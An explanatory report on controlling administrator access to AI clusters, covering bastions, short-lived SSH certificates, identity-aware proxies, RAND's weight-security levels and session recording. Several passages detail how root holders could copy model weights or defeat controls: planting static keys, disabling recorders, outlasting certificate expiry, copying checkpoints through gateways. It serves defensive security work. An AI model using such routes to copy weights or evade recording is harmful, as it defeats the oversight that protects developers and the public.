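# Privileged Administrator Access to AI Clusters: Bastions, Short-Lived Credentials, Just-in-Time Grants and Multi-Party Approval

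## What cluster administrators can reach, and how their access can be abused

Privileged administrator access is the ability to read or change almost anything on a computer system. On Linux, the operating system of nearly all AI clusters, that usually means control of root, the account exempt from normal permission checks. Every AI company has to give someone this access, typically the site reliability engineers who keep its large systems running. The machines they look after hold model weights, the trained numbers that make up an AI model. Anyone who copies the weights can run the model elsewhere, without the developer's safeguards and monitoring.

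Security teams can limit this power in several ways. They can require administrators to connect through a bastion host, a hardened server that controls access to the production machines. They can issue login credentials that expire within hours, or make just-in-time grants, which give someone privileges that end automatically after a limited time. They can also require multi-party approval, so that a second authorised person must agree before an access request or command goes through. The value of these controls depends on what an administrator could do without them.

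### Why people have to repair clusters

An AI cluster is a group of servers, called nodes, that work together to train a model or use one to answer users' requests (inference). Each node has ordinary processors, memory and several accelerators, usually GPUs, that do most of the arithmetic. Lablup's *From Detection to Recovery* (2026) describes a fairly small Korean cluster with 63 nodes of eight GPUs each, a shared file store, and separate networks for GPU traffic, storage and management. Five organisations ran it together, including a cloud operator, the model's developer and the storage vendor, so the people who run a cluster may not all work for the company whose model is on it.

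Hardware in large GPU clusters fails often. *Training LLMs with Fault Tolerant HSDP on 100,000 GPUs* (Salpekar, Varma and colleagues, 2026) puts the failure rate at one every 18 minutes for Meta's training on 100,000 GPUs. In an earlier job on about 32,000 GPUs, faulty GPU memory caused 22.9% of the interruptions. Another 18% came from devices on PCIe, the link between a processor and its GPUs and drives, including drives that a firmware bug had made read-only. Hung jobs, kernel faults and host maintenance caused many of the others.

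Software handles much of this without anyone logging in. *Leto* (2026) cites 19 ByteDance training jobs in which restarting on the same hardware fixed 22.7% of failures, and a 256-GPU study in which restarts fixed 73%. The remaining failures can take a long time to fix. On Lablup's cluster, some fault codes required a GPU reset or a node reboot, and automatic retries resumed training in only four of twelve episodes. *ReviveMoE* (2026) cites hardware failure rates at IBM of 2–5% a month, with many failures requiring the vendor, and *SIGMA* (2025) describes repairs that last several days. Storage also needs managing. A training job regularly saves a checkpoint, a copy of its state that includes the weights, and on the Korean cluster checkpoints increased shared storage use from about 450 to 963 terabytes in 55 days.

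Repair sometimes requires looking at the weights. Salpekar and colleagues traced 37 interruptions from numerical errors and silent data corruption to seven machines, in investigations that took several hours to several days. In one of them, the engineers found 32 consecutive parameters, out of two trillion, whose values had suddenly jumped, and used their position in the model to identify the faulty server.

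### SSH and the other routes to root

Administrators normally reach a node through SSH (Secure Shell), which opens an encrypted command line on a remote machine. They usually prove their identity with a key pair, two mathematically linked files. The private key stays on the administrator's laptop, and the public key goes on a list on each server. At login, the laptop signs data with the private key and the server checks the signature with the public key, so the private key never crosses the network. An administrator whose account is allowed to become root can read any file, stop any process and install any software on that node.

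A plain SSH key has no expiry date, so it works until somebody removes the public key from every server. It is the classic example of standing access, which means privileges that an account holds all the time, whether or not anyone is using them.

Closing SSH does little good if other routes to the nodes stay open. Many clusters run on Kubernetes, which assigns containers (packaged programs) to nodes from a central control plane. Kubernetes' *Role Based Access Control Good Practices* lists several permissions that can lead to control of a node. A user who can start a privileged pod, which is a group of containers running with much of the usual isolation switched off, can break through to the node underneath. A user who can create arbitrary storage volumes can mount the node's own file system. Members of the built-in group system:masters skip every permission check, even after their assigned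 roles are deleted. The right to "get" nodes/proxy lets a user run commands in every pod on a node and bypass the audit log, even though the permission looks read-only.

Slurm, a scheduler common on research clusters, has much the same problem despite its different design. According to the *Quick Start Administrator Guide* from Slurm's developer, SchedMD, a Slurm program must run as root on every compute node because it starts and manages users' jobs. The nodes authenticate one another with a shared key. SchedMD warns that if a workstation can submit jobs directly, a user with root on that workstation could read the key and run jobs as root on the cluster. SchedMD's *Prolog and Epilog Guide* explains that Slurm's configuration can also name a script to run on a compute node before a job starts, normally as root. Permission to edit that configuration is therefore roughly equivalent to root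 access.

Customers manage rented machines through the cloud console, a web page with a programming interface behind it. An administrator who uses the console may never log in to a node, but with enough permissions they can copy a machine's disk and attach the copy to their own machine, or set a script to run as root at the next boot. They can often grant further permissions, including to themselves.

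The file store holds complete checkpoints. A storage administrator with full rights over the store can read them without access to the console or the nodes, unless the cluster encrypted them before writing them.

Administrators can also reach the deployment pipeline, the software that builds programs and rolls them out to the machines. Anyone who can push a change through it without anyone else's involvement can run their own code on every node that accepts the change, with the privileges of the program it replaces. Google Cloud's *Best practices for AI workload security on GKE*, a guide to its Kubernetes service, recommends admitting only signed container images. This helps against an administrator only if they cannot also sign images.

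The lowest-level route is the management controller, a small separate computer built into most servers, with its own network connection. Technicians need it because it keeps working when the server is off or has crashed. They can use it to switch the power, watch the console, update firmware and start the machine from a disk image of their choice. Someone who starts the machine this way can read an unencrypted disk without a password for the installed system. Since the controller runs outside the operating system, the operating system's logs may show little more than a reboot.

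### Why encrypted storage does not stop root

Encryption at rest protects model weights on a stolen disk. It does much less against an administrator with root on a running node, because the weights must be decrypted before the model can run. When a job starts, it presents its credentials, and either the storage service or the job itself decrypts the weights. The decrypted weights then pass into the node's memory and on to the GPUs. An administrator with root can read the memory of the process that loaded them, copy any decrypted file left on the local disk, or use the job's credentials to fetch the weights again.

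*Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs* (Asad and Grunseid, 2026) also says that, by default, weights are in plaintext in host memory during inference, where a sufficiently privileged party can read them. Confidential computing encrypts data in use and includes accelerators that block access from the host. However, Google Cloud warns that its confidential nodes do not protect against authorised users with node-level access, and tells customers to restrict SSH, container shells and node debugging instead.

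Large models do not fit on one machine. The Korean training job spread each copy of its model over ten nodes, so root on a single node would have given a thief only part of the weights from memory. This protection is limited because an administrator's credentials normally open all the nodes, and the checkpoints hold the complete weights in one place.

### Two adversaries and four questions

Both compromised and malicious administrators can misuse these routes. A compromised administrator is honest, but an outsider controls their account, device or session, perhaps after a phishing email or an infected download. A malicious administrator deliberately abuses access that the company properly granted.

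Measures against malicious insiders also protect against outsiders, but the reverse does not hold. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) notes that reducing the risk from insiders also reduces the risk from attackers who pose as them. By contrast, a physical security key that the user has to touch will stop an outsider who has only copied a password, but not a malicious administrator who owns the key. A company that reports progress against stolen credentials may therefore have made none against malicious staff.

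Four questions bring out the difference in any access system:

1. What can one administrator do alone?
2. What does a thief of the account or laptop gain?
3. What does a malicious administrator keep, once all the controls are in place?
4. What record survives?

If an administrator has a permanent root key and no other controls are in place, they can copy the weights alone. A thief who gets the key and can reach the servers has the same power until someone notices and removes the key, while a malicious administrator keeps all of that power. Root can also alter or delete the logs on the machine, so the only trustworthy entries are those already sent to a system this administrator does not control.

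### RAND's security levels and the number of people with access

*Securing AI Model Weights* also introduced the scale that AI companies and policymakers now use for model-weight security. RAND interviewed 32 experts, including people from national security agencies, the security industry and AI companies, and sorted attackers into five classes by resources and skill. Each security level (SL) is the protection needed against one class, and includes the measures of the levels below it.

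| Level | Attackers it should stop | Some measures that affect administrators |
|---|---|---|
| SL1 | Amateurs | Multifactor login; a log of which account accessed the weights |
| SL2 | Professionals making opportunistic, moderate-effort attempts | Weights only on servers, never on laptops; hardware security keys; logs that nobody can edit |
| SL3 | Cybercrime syndicates and insiders | No direct reading of weights through authorised interfaces, except on an isolated network; no persistent access; two people to approve sensitive code |
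| SL4 | Standard operations by leading state-backed groups | Hardware limits on data leaving the weight store; hardware protection for logs |
| SL5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states | Completely isolated storage; supervised physical access for everyone |

RAND's scale covers insider threats only from SL3. It explicitly excludes them from SL2, although they are among the biggest risks to a system at that level. In 2024, RAND considered SL5 unachievable. In the talk *Security*, Thiergart (2025), who co-leads a task force working towards SL5, guessed in May 2025 that most frontier labs were finishing SL2 and moving towards SL3. If this personal estimate was right, most labs had not yet reached the first level designed to account for malicious administrators.

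RAND's most direct advice about insiders is to cut the number of people authorised to access the weights. At SL3, it proposes that no more than 100 people be able to run their own code against the weights through an output-limited interface, 50 to work with them directly on an isolated network, and 20 to copy them. Several people, including a senior executive, must approve each full copy. Some experts insisted that weights cannot be secure unless the number of authorised people falls to the low tens, while others thought such a cut unnecessary, unworkable or unjustified.

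RAND proposes easing the dispute by limiting the harm that people who keep their access can do. It says direct read access "enables trivial copying", so most users should go through an interface that returns data slowly. In one of its examples, the interface allows 400 kilobytes an hour, so copying a terabyte would take about 285 years. RAND advises assuming that a model's useful size is at least ten times smaller than its size in memory, since a compressed or partial copy might still work. A tenfold reduction would cut the time to about 28 years.

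This looks like a good tradeoff for researchers, but it is less convincing for administrators, because whoever maintains the server that enforces the limit can use root access to switch off a limit that exists only in software. RAND's SL4 moves the limit into hardware, on the principle that software assurances can no longer be trusted at the most critical points. Below SL4, the limit on researchers is only as strong as the controls on administrators.

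## Short-lived SSH certificates at Facebook and Netflix

### How static keys pile up

A Linux server usually keeps each account's list of permitted public keys in a text file called authorized_keys, and administrators often forget to remove old entries. Ylonen, Turner and colleagues (2015) warned in *Security of Interactive and Automated Access Management Using Secure Shell (SSH)*, a guide for the US standards institute NIST, that many organisations don't know how many keys they have set up or who holds copies. Some large enterprises had hundreds of thousands or millions of keys for automated access, and a sizable share of these keys gave access to root or other sensitive accounts.

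Ylonen, who invented SSH, and Turner both worked for companies that sell key-management tools, so they had some commercial interest in the problem. But engineers at Netflix and the software company Intercom later quoted the same warning in talks on why they use certificates. Heilman, in *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)*, also quotes Ylonen's finding that in many organisations about 10% of authorised keys give root or administrator access.

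Static SSH keys help both outside attackers and malicious administrators. An outsider can copy a private key from a laptop or backup, and a key found on one server may give access to another. A malicious administrator can generate a new key pair and add the public key to an authorized_keys file. The new key bypasses any privileged access management system the company uses to record administrators' sessions, and Ylonen and colleagues say the key may go unnoticed for years.

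*How Netflix Gives All Its Engineers SSH Access* (Lewis, 2016) cites ShapeShift, a cryptocurrency exchange that thieves robbed three times in a month. After an insider stole funds, the company changed all its keys and rebuilt its systems on a new cloud provider, but it lost money again. Lewis attributes the later thefts to one stolen SSH key and a backdoor. Someone had also wiped the server logs.

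### One login at Facebook

SSH certificates replace these lists. A certificate contains a public key and information about whose it is, what it gives access to and when it expires, all signed by a certificate authority (CA). Each server needs only the CA's public key to check the signature. When an engineer leaves, the CA stops issuing certificates to them, and nobody has to edit files on thousands of machines.

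Facebook described its version in an engineering post whose sample certificate dates from January 2016. A login works like this:

1. The engineer connects to a bastion host from a trusted network. Firewalls block direct SSH connections to production.
2. The bastion checks the engineer's account against a central directory and requires a second factor, so a stolen password isn't enough.
3. A background process asks the CA for a certificate. The CA receives the engineer's public key, runs its checks and returns a signed certificate listing the engineer's principals, which are labels for what they may access.
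4. The engineer connects from the bastion to a production machine, most often as root. The machine checks the CA's signature, the dates and the principals.

The production machine does all of step 4 by itself. Facebook wanted this because engineers may need to log in when the central login service has failed. The protection is partial because the bastion still uses the central directory, and an engineer without a valid certificate has to go through it. Certificates also don't help when engineers can't reach the bastion over the network, as in Facebook's 2021 outage.

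Facebook doesn't put SSH certificates on laptops, because it can't easily control everything employees run on them. Someone who steals a laptop therefore finds no certificate on it, and still has to get through the bastion's two-factor login from a trusted network. Malware on a laptop in use is harder to stop, because it may be able to type commands into a session the engineer has already opened.

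### How principals limit a certificate

Each production server has a file for each local account, listing the principals that may log in to that account. In Facebook's worked example, the file for root on a web server contains zone-webservers and root-everywhere. The server accepts a certificate if at least one of the certificate's principals is in the file. An engineer whose certificate lists only zone-webservers can log in as root on the web servers, but not on the database servers, which belong to zone-databases.

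The principal `root-everywhere` is for people who need to log in to every machine. Facebook considers it easier to manage than listing every zone in a certificate. A certificate with this principal is also the most valuable one to steal, since it gives access to the whole fleet.

An AI company could use zones to separate its GPU nodes from its checkpoint storage, so that someone who repairs GPUs cannot log in to the file store. But zones only restrict logins, and anyone with root on a GPU node could still read the weights there.

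### Finding the person behind a shared root account

When several people log in as root, the usual Unix login records show only that root logged in. Certificates solve this because the SSH server logs the certificate's ID and serial number. In Facebook's example, the entry for a root login includes the ID "mfdutra", which identifies the engineer. In *Managing SSH Access Without Managing SSH Keys*, a talk about Intercom's system, Sheridan compares a log entry for a certificate, which contains the ID "niall_1503934975", with one for a plain key, which contains only the key's fingerprint. An investigator would need another record to find the plain key's owner.

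Facebook also collects logs from its entire fleet in real time and keeps them in a long-term database, beyond the reach of an engineer who has root only on the production machine. Failed logins can be useful evidence too, and OpenSSH, the most common SSH software on Linux, added more detail about them in version 10.1, released in October 2025. Servers now log which certificate they refused and why, according to OpenSSH's *Call for testing* (2025).

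If an outsider uses a stolen certificate, these log entries will identify the engineer it was issued to instead of the outsider. They also record only the login, so finding out what someone did as root requires other records.

### Netflix's certificates last minutes

Netflix built a similar system called BLESS, short for Bastion's Lambda Ephemeral SSH Service, and released the code in 2016. Engineers log in to a bastion through single sign-on, one company login for many systems, and confirm with a second factor. The CA then issues a certificate for the connection to the production machine. The CA runs on AWS Lambda, an Amazon service that runs code on request, and doesn't depend on Netflix's own systems, so engineers can still get certificates when they need to restart those systems.

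The main difference is how long the certificates last. The commands in Facebook's post create a certificate valid for one week, although the post suggests a period such as 24 hours for companies with an automated CA. Lewis's sample certificate lasts four minutes, and Netflix's Bryan Payne said five minutes in a 2017 interview for QCon New York's *BLESS*. Certificates can expire this quickly because the system can issue a new one for every connection, so each has to last only long enough for the login. Lewis's sample certificate also works from only one network address, which makes a copy less useful elsewhere.

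Netflix gave all its engineers SSH access to production. It analysed certificate requests and session logs and sent alerts about suspicious use, rather than slowing engineers down with approvals. This approach suits a company that can repair most damage afterwards, but an AI company can't recall a stolen copy of its weights. BLESS does far more against stolen credentials than against malicious engineers, who can get a valid certificate whenever they want.

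Ecosyste.ms, an index of open-source software, recorded in March 2025 that the BLESS code had last changed in August 2024, so the public project may no longer be active.

### How long a stolen credential works

Suppose a certificate is valid for a period T, and a thief is equally likely to copy it at any moment in that period. Its remaining life at the time of the theft is then spread evenly between zero and T, with an average of T/2. The chance that it still works at time d after the theft is 1 − d/T, or zero if d is longer than T.

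| Credential | Valid for | Average remaining life | Chance that it works an hour after the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| Static key | No limit | Until someone removes it | 100%, unless someone has removed it |
| Certificate in Facebook's example | 1 week | 3.5 days | 99.4% |
| Certificate of the length Facebook suggests | 24 hours | 12 hours | 95.8% |
| BLESS certificate | 5 minutes | 2.5 minutes | 0% |

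Cutting a certificate's validity period from a week to five minutes reduces its average remaining life by a factor of about 2,000. This helps most against slow thieves, such as someone who finds an old backup or buys stolen credentials. A 24-hour certificate does little against a thief who is ready to act, because a one-terabyte checkpoint can cross a 10-gigabit link in about 13 minutes.

The calculation also assumes a single theft, but an intruder who stays on the bastion can take each new certificate as it arrives. Suppose they stay for three days, leave with the latest certificate, and can still reach production another way. Their total access averages 156 hours with one-week certificates, 84 hours with 24-hour certificates, and just over 72 hours with five-minute certificates. Shortening certificates from 24 hours to five minutes cuts this total by only about 14%, and finding the intruder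 sooner would probably help more.

### What expiry leaves open

Expiry stops new logins but doesn't end existing sessions. According to Arch Linux's online copy of the manual for ssh-keygen, OpenSSH's certificate tool, a certificate is invalid when presented outside its validity dates. *SSH Certificate Format* (Miller, 2026), a draft internet standard by an OpenSSH developer, requires servers to check those dates when making authentication or authorisation decisions. Neither document requires the server to disconnect anyone later, and Lewis states that sessions stay open after the certificate expires. A thief who logs in just before a five-minute certificate expires could stay connected for days, unless the company limits session length separately. Ylonen and colleagues recommend disconnecting inactive sessions, but an attacker can avoid that by staying active.

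Engineers often load certificates into an agent, a program that keeps their keys in memory. In a smaller improvement, OpenSSH 10.1 sets certificates to be removed from the agent five minutes after they expire, according to Maste (2026) in *OpenSSH*. A CA's operator can still easily issue a long-lived certificate by mistake, because ssh-keygen creates certificates that last into the distant future unless the operator sets an end date. This brings back the problem of static keys.

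The bastion is a weak point in both designs. Facebook's bastion holds the private keys and certificates of engineers who are working, so an intruder with root on it can use them. Netflix's address restriction doesn't stop an intruder on the bastion, who connects from the approved address.

An intruder on Netflix's bastion might also be able to falsify the record. The instructions for Netflix's *BLESS* suggest allowing only the bastion to request certificates, and in the sample program the requester supplies the engineer's name. The intruder could then request a certificate in an engineer's name, unless the CA verifies the engineer independently.

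A malicious administrator with root can also keep access after their certificate expires by adding a static key to authorized_keys or configuring the server to trust their own CA. Ylonen and colleagues recommend regularly searching every server for authorised keys and comparing them with a record of approvals. Since root can tamper with a search that runs on the same machine, the search and the approvals need protection from the administrators they are meant to check.

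### Protecting the CA and cancelling certificates

Whoever holds the CA's private key can create a certificate for anyone with any ID and expiry date. Every server that trusts the CA will accept it, and the logs will contain whatever name that person chose. Miller warns that the same happens if an attacker gets the CA to sign something it shouldn't. The few people who run the CA can therefore have more power than the administrators who use it.

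Miller's draft suggests keeping the key in a separate signing service, in a hardware device or offline. OpenSSH can sign with a key held in a hardware token. Netflix recommends running BLESS in its own AWS account, because anyone who can change the code may be able to reach the key. It also encrypts the key's password with Amazon's key-management service. Hardware makes the key hard to copy, but someone who controls the signing service can still request certificates until the company removes their access. Requiring a second person to approve changes to the service would be a better defence against malicious CA administrators.

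Companies also need a way to replace the CA key. Netflix recommends creating several keys in advance, putting all the public keys on the servers and keeping the spare private keys offline. If the active key leaks, the company can switch to a spare immediately. It must still remove the old public key from every server, because a thief can use the leaked key to sign certificates for any server that still trusts it.

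The company can block a single stolen certificate by adding it to a revocation list, a file of certificates that servers must refuse. OpenSSH's format can use as little as one bit per certificate if it identifies them by serial number. This requires unique serial numbers, but ssh-keygen sets the number to zero by default, and the samples from Netflix and Intercom both show zero. A company can revoke certificates with a serial number of zero by ID instead.

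Red Hat's *Revoking an SSH CA Certificate* explains that OpenSSH has no mechanism for distributing the revocation list, so the company must copy it to every server by other means. If a server can't read the file, it refuses public-key logins for all users, and a distribution mistake could therefore lock out the administrators. A stolen five-minute certificate will often expire before the list arrives, so fast and reliable distribution matters much more for one-week certificates. In either case, the company has to close the thief's open sessions separately.

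If Facebook can't identify or revoke a stolen certificate, its last resort is to replace the whole CA, so it advises keeping track of every certificate issued. In 2015, Ylonen and colleagues raised a related objection to certificates. An auditor can see which keys grant access to a server by inspecting its authorized_keys files, but certificates require the auditor to check the CA's records as well, and most organisations had no systematic record of what they had issued.

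Certificates can also prove a server's identity to an administrator. Normally, SSH shows the server's key on the first connection and asks the user to confirm it. People may approve it without checking, which lets an attacker impersonate the server. With a host certificate, the administrator's software checks that the CA signed the certificate and that it matches the server's name. This is useful on large clusters, where staff often replace machines and would otherwise see many unfamiliar keys. BLESS can also issue host certificates.

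### Certificates and single sign-on in 2025 and 2026

OpenSSH has supported certificates since 2010, and Miller's June 2026 draft lists eight other implementations, including the popular Windows program PuTTY. The draft would make OpenSSH's certificate format a common standard.

OpenSSH 10.3, released in April 2026, changed how servers match principals in two ways. Until then, a certificate with no principals could match any principal, which was intentional but risky if a CA issued such a certificate by accident. The second change fixed a bug that could cause wrong matches if a principal's name contained a comma. The Cyber Security Agency of Singapore's *High Severity Vulnerability in OpenSSH* warned that this bug could give an attacker root access. Both problems arose only when a user's authorized_keys file named the trusted CA. OpenSSH (2026) says that they did not affect CAs trusted through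 the server's main configuration, which is the method in Facebook's post.

More OpenSSH bugs are likely to be disclosed soon. Miller (2026) reported in *Announce* in August that the OpenSSH team had received many security reports from AI models or people using them, although many had no security impact. The team now releases fixes more often because it expects attackers can probably find the same bugs. Companies that rely on a bastion need to install these fixes quickly.

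Many current systems issue the certificate after a single sign-on login. *Isambard-AI* (2024) describes a plan for a British AI supercomputer in which researchers would log in through their own institutions and receive SSH certificates signed by a CA that the login machines trust. The plan covers ordinary users rather than the cluster's administrators, but the mechanism is the same. Companies can also buy this mechanism as part of a gateway that a third party runs.

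A guide from HashiCorp, which sells the secrets-management system Vault, includes a sample certificate from January 2026. After the user logs in, Vault checks which principals their role allows and signs a certificate valid for 30 minutes. The CA's private key never leaves Vault. By the earlier calculation, a stolen certificate would work for another 15 minutes on average.

However, the sample login also gives the user a renewable Vault token that lasts 768 hours (32 days). A thief who copies the token from the laptop can keep requesting new certificates for 16 days on average, even without renewing it. The length of the thief's access therefore depends on the longest-lasting credential that can obtain a certificate. A company that wants the full benefit of 30-minute certificates has to shorten the token's life too, or require a second factor for each new certificate.

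OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH) removes the separate CA. Cloudflare's *Open-sourcing OpenPubkey SSH (OPKSSH)* (2025) announced its release as free software in March 2025. According to Heilman, the user runs a login command that creates a temporary key pair and opens the company's normal sign-on page. The identity provider, such as Google or Okta, returns a signed token that ties the user's email address to the new public key. The user's computer sends this token to the server inside an SSH certificate. A program on the server checks the provider's signature, the expiry date and the key, then looks for the email address in a list of authorised users.

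This partly answers the objection about auditing, because an administrator can see who has access by reading the email addresses on the server. But the identity provider now has the power that the CA had, so an attacker who controls it could log in as anyone on the list. OPKSSH also stores the private key on the user's computer, which Facebook refused to do, and by default the key works for 24 hours.

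## Gateways that check identity and record sessions: Cloudflare and Teleport

SSH certificates help a company identify who logged in, but the company needs a record of the session to find out what an administrator then did as root. It can conveniently record sessions at an identity-aware proxy, a gateway that checks the user, the device and the company's policy for each connection before passing it on.

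### How the proxy differs from a bastion

Administrators who connect through an identity-aware proxy type an ordinary SSH command on their own computer, and the proxy either connects them to the server or refuses. They have no account on the proxy and can't run commands there, whereas engineers at Facebook and Netflix have to log in to a bastion before they can reach production. The proxy's policy can combine conditions on the person, device, target server and login name. For example, a company could let an engineer on a managed laptop log in as root on the GPU nodes but only as an unprivileged user on the file store, and block all of that engineer's access from a personal computer. A bastion's login check decides only who gets onto the bastion, so Facebook uses principals on each production server to control access beyond it.

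Vendors call this approach zero trust because a connection from inside the company network gets no special treatment. Customers still have to trust the proxy, and the people who run it have accounts on its machines.

### A connection through Cloudflare

Cloudflare (2024) introduced its version, SSH with Access for Infrastructure, on 1 October. It grew out of BastionZero, a company that had joined Cloudflare in May of that year. The customer installs Cloudflare's client program on staff computers, links its servers to Cloudflare's network through a tunnel, and sets the servers to trust a CA that Cloudflare runs. Goldberg, Samborski and Lipman, in *Fearless SSH*, describe what happens when an administrator connects:

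1. The administrator, already signed in to the client program, types an SSH command with a server address and a login name such as root.
2. Cloudflare recognises the address and port, and sends the connection to its SSH proxy.
3. The proxy takes the administrator's identity from the client program and checks the policy, which can require a second factor, a device in good condition or a particular country. If the policy doesn't allow this person to use this login name on this server, the proxy refuses and logs the refusal.
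4. If the policy allows it, the proxy opens its own SSH connection to the server. It presents a certificate from Cloudflare's CA that names the permitted login and expires after three minutes.
5. The proxy sets up a second encrypted connection, to the administrator's SSH program. This one needs no password or key, because the client program has already identified the user.
6. The proxy decrypts what arrives from the administrator, logs the commands and encrypts them again for the server.

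SSH uses host keys to expose this kind of interception, so the proxy needs one that the administrator's computer will accept. It derives this key from the real server's host key and a secret tied to the customer's account. The administrator confirms the derived key once, and it stays the same on later connections. If the real server's key changes, the derived key changes too, and the administrator sees SSH's usual warning.

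The certificate never reaches the laptop, so someone who copies the laptop's files finds no SSH credential to use elsewhere. Facebook needed a bastion to get the same protection. But malware on a signed-in laptop can run the same SSH command as its owner and pass the proxy's identity and device checks. Cloudflare's current setup guide, *SSH with Access for Infrastructure*, describes an optional defence that requires the administrator to touch a hardware key, and possibly enter its PIN, for each new connection. Malware then can't easily open connections by itself, although it may be able to use a session that the administrator has opened.

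The three-minute limit applies only to the login. Sessions can last up to about ten hours, long enough to move 4.5 terabytes at one gigabit per second. The service supports scp, sftp and rsync, the standard tools for copying files over SSH. An administrator with permission to log in as root could therefore copy a checkpoint out through the gateway, unless something else limits the amount of data. Cloudflare doesn't support port forwarding, which carries other network traffic inside an SSH connection.

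These checks apply only to connections that pass through the gateway, so a server that still accepts old static keys over another network path remains open to anyone who holds them. Cloudflare recommends blocking users of the client program from the private network by default, with exceptions for approved servers. Its policies identify servers by their names in Cloudflare's system, so renaming a server there can accidentally remove it from the policy.

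### What the customer has to trust Cloudflare with

Cloudflare stores command logs for download but can't read them. The customer creates a key pair and uploads the public key, which the proxy uses to encrypt the logs, so only someone with the private key can read them. According to Cloudflare's *SSH command logs*, the logs include the user's email address, the server, the start and end times, and a replayable copy of the session.

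However, Cloudflare describes delivery of these downloadable logs as "best effort", so some could go missing. Customers on its Enterprise plan can have logs sent to their own storage with guaranteed delivery, but Cloudflare doesn't encrypt those copies with the customer's key, so customers have to protect them with the storage system's own access controls. An AI company would probably want both copies, since the one in its own storage gives investigators a complete record and the encrypted one is safer from theft.

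Command logging starts only after the customer uploads a public key, and it stops for every server if someone removes the key. Only people whose sessions the system doesn't record should therefore be able to upload or remove the key.

Cloudflare can read sessions even when the logs are encrypted, because every command, reply and copied file passes through its proxy in plaintext. Cloudflare also holds the CA's private key, and one CA covers all of a customer's servers. Someone who took control of the signing service could obtain a certificate to log in as root on any of those servers and reach it through Cloudflare's tunnel. The hardware-key check wouldn't stop this, because the proxy performs it and the server checks only the certificate.

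A small company may still be safer this way, because Cloudflare can probably guard a CA better than a few busy engineers can. The tradeoff is worse for an AI company trying to keep its weights from a foreign state, because it can limit and vet the people who run its own CA but not Cloudflare's staff.

Other products leave the CA key with the customer. Twingate's *Privileged Access for SSH Overview* describes a gateway that can hold the key itself or send signing requests to HashiCorp's Vault. Twingate recommends Vault for production because it keeps the key off the gateway's disk and logs every signature.

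### What a terminal recording misses

Teleport, an open-source access system that companies can run themselves, has three main parts. An Auth Service issues certificates and collects recordings, a Proxy Service accepts administrators' connections, and a program on each server handles the SSH session. By default, the program on the server records the session, because the proxy can't read the encrypted traffic between the administrator and the server.

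Teleport's ordinary SSH recording captures everything the terminal displays but not keystrokes, so a password that the terminal hides normally stays out of the recording. Scribery's *Tlog*, the manual for a free Linux recording tool, describes a broader method. Tlog starts when the user logs in, sits between the terminal and the user's shell, and can log both what the user types and what the terminal displays. It sends the recording to the system log as searchable text messages, which a central server can collect. By default, playback stops if a message is missing or out of order, which alerts the reviewer to a gap.

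Both tools record the text exchanged between an administrator and a computer, but much of the administrator's work doesn't appear in that text. If an engineer runs a repair script, the recording contains the command that started it and anything the script printed, which may be nothing. A malicious script could read a checkpoint and send it to another machine without printing anything. Teleport acknowledges that users can also disguise their commands.

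File transfers are hard to follow for the same reason, since copying a file may put little or nothing on the screen. Cloudflare's log has fields for the type of session and its recorded content, but no separate field for a copied file's name or size. An investigator who suspected a theft of weights would also want the file store's access log and a record of how much data left the network.

Teleport's *Enhanced Session Recording for SSH with BPF* describes a way to fill part of this gap. BPF is a Linux feature that runs small monitoring programs inside the kernel, the core of the operating system. A program must go through the kernel to start another program or open a network connection, so Teleport can record these events whether or not anything appears on the screen. In the documentation's example, one entry shows that a user ran curl, a common download tool, with the address of a weather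 website, and a second shows curl connecting to an IP address. Both entries include the user's email address, so they are easy to trace to a person even if several people share an account.

A company has to switch this feature on for each server. Teleport then records programs and network connections by default, but it records disk activity only if someone adds that to the user's role. A company protecting checkpoints would probably want the disk records too, even though a busy storage server would produce a large number of entries.

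| Type of record | What it captures | What it can miss |
|---|---|---|
| Terminal recording on the server | Text on the screen and, in some tools, keystrokes | Anything a program does without displaying it |
| Kernel record on the server | Programs started, connections opened and, if switched on, disk activity | Work done outside the recorded session, or after root interferes |
| Recording at the proxy | Commands and text that pass through the gateway | Anything a program does without displaying it, and connections that avoid the gateway |

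### Keeping the recording away from root

Tlog can run under its own user account so the person it records can't interfere with it. This stops ordinary users but not anyone with root access. Kernel records have the same weakness. Teleport warns that anyone with root can disable or alter the recorder, or act outside the recorded session. Teleport also says companies must restrict outgoing network traffic separately to prevent unauthorised transfers.

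Recording at the proxy solves part of this problem, because root on a GPU node gives an administrator no control over the proxy. Teleport offers this mode but considers it less secure than recording on the server. Normally, the proxy stores no secrets and can't see the decrypted session. When it records sessions, an attacker who takes it over may be able to read them and the users' keys from its memory. The older form of this mode also requires administrators to let the proxy use the keys on their laptops, but Teleport has removed that requirement for servers that run standard OpenSSH.

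Teleport's objection mainly concerns outsiders who might break into the proxy. An AI company also has to consider its own administrators, who already have root on the servers and would find a recorder on another machine much harder to defeat. The company could record at the proxy and keep kernel records on the server too. If the kernel records stopped while the proxy still showed an active session, the security team would know something was wrong. Teleport supports fewer features when it records at the proxy, so the company might need a separate tool for the kernel records.

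In Teleport's asynchronous mode, the recorder writes to the local disk and uploads the recording when the session ends. Until then, someone who controls that machine could delete or damage the file. Encryption makes the file harder to alter convincingly but doesn't prevent deletion.

In synchronous mode, the recorder sends each event to the Auth Service as it happens. An administrator who tampers with the recorder can still affect later events, but not those already sent. If the recorder can't send an event, Teleport ends the session. This protects the record but makes repairs harder during a network failure, when administrators may need access most. In asynchronous mode, a session continues even if the Auth Service goes down.

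Recordings can also be incomplete by accident. Tlog has an optional setting that discards output above a certain rate, and HashiCorp's *Session recording* warns that the Boundary gateway may fail to record if a worker machine runs low on disk space. Companies therefore need an alert for any session without a complete recording. Otherwise, they may not discover the gap until they investigate an incident.

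Session recordings should go to storage that the cluster's administrators don't control, with a rule against deleting them before a set date. Teleport can store them with a cloud provider, and only its Auth Service writes to that storage. But anyone who can run Teleport's management tool on the Auth Service's computer has full permissions over the system, so moving recordings from the GPU nodes to the Auth Service adds little protection if the same people run both.

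### Who watches the recordings

Arent (2025), in *AI Session Recording Summaries for SSH, Kubernetes Exec, and Postgres*, says that Teleport's customers can easily produce more than 5,000 hours of recordings a month. A company with 5,000 hours would need about 31 full-time reviewers, each working 160 hours a month, to watch them all at normal speed. Faster playback would reduce that number, but few companies would consider watching recordings a good use of their engineers.

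Random sampling takes less reviewer time but catches less misconduct. If reviewers watch a random 2% of sessions, a malicious administrator who misbehaves in ten separate sessions has about an 18% chance of having at least one of them reviewed. Someone who copies the weights in a single session has only a 2% chance of being reviewed. Sampling may discourage bad habits, but it is a weak defence against a theft that can be completed in one session.

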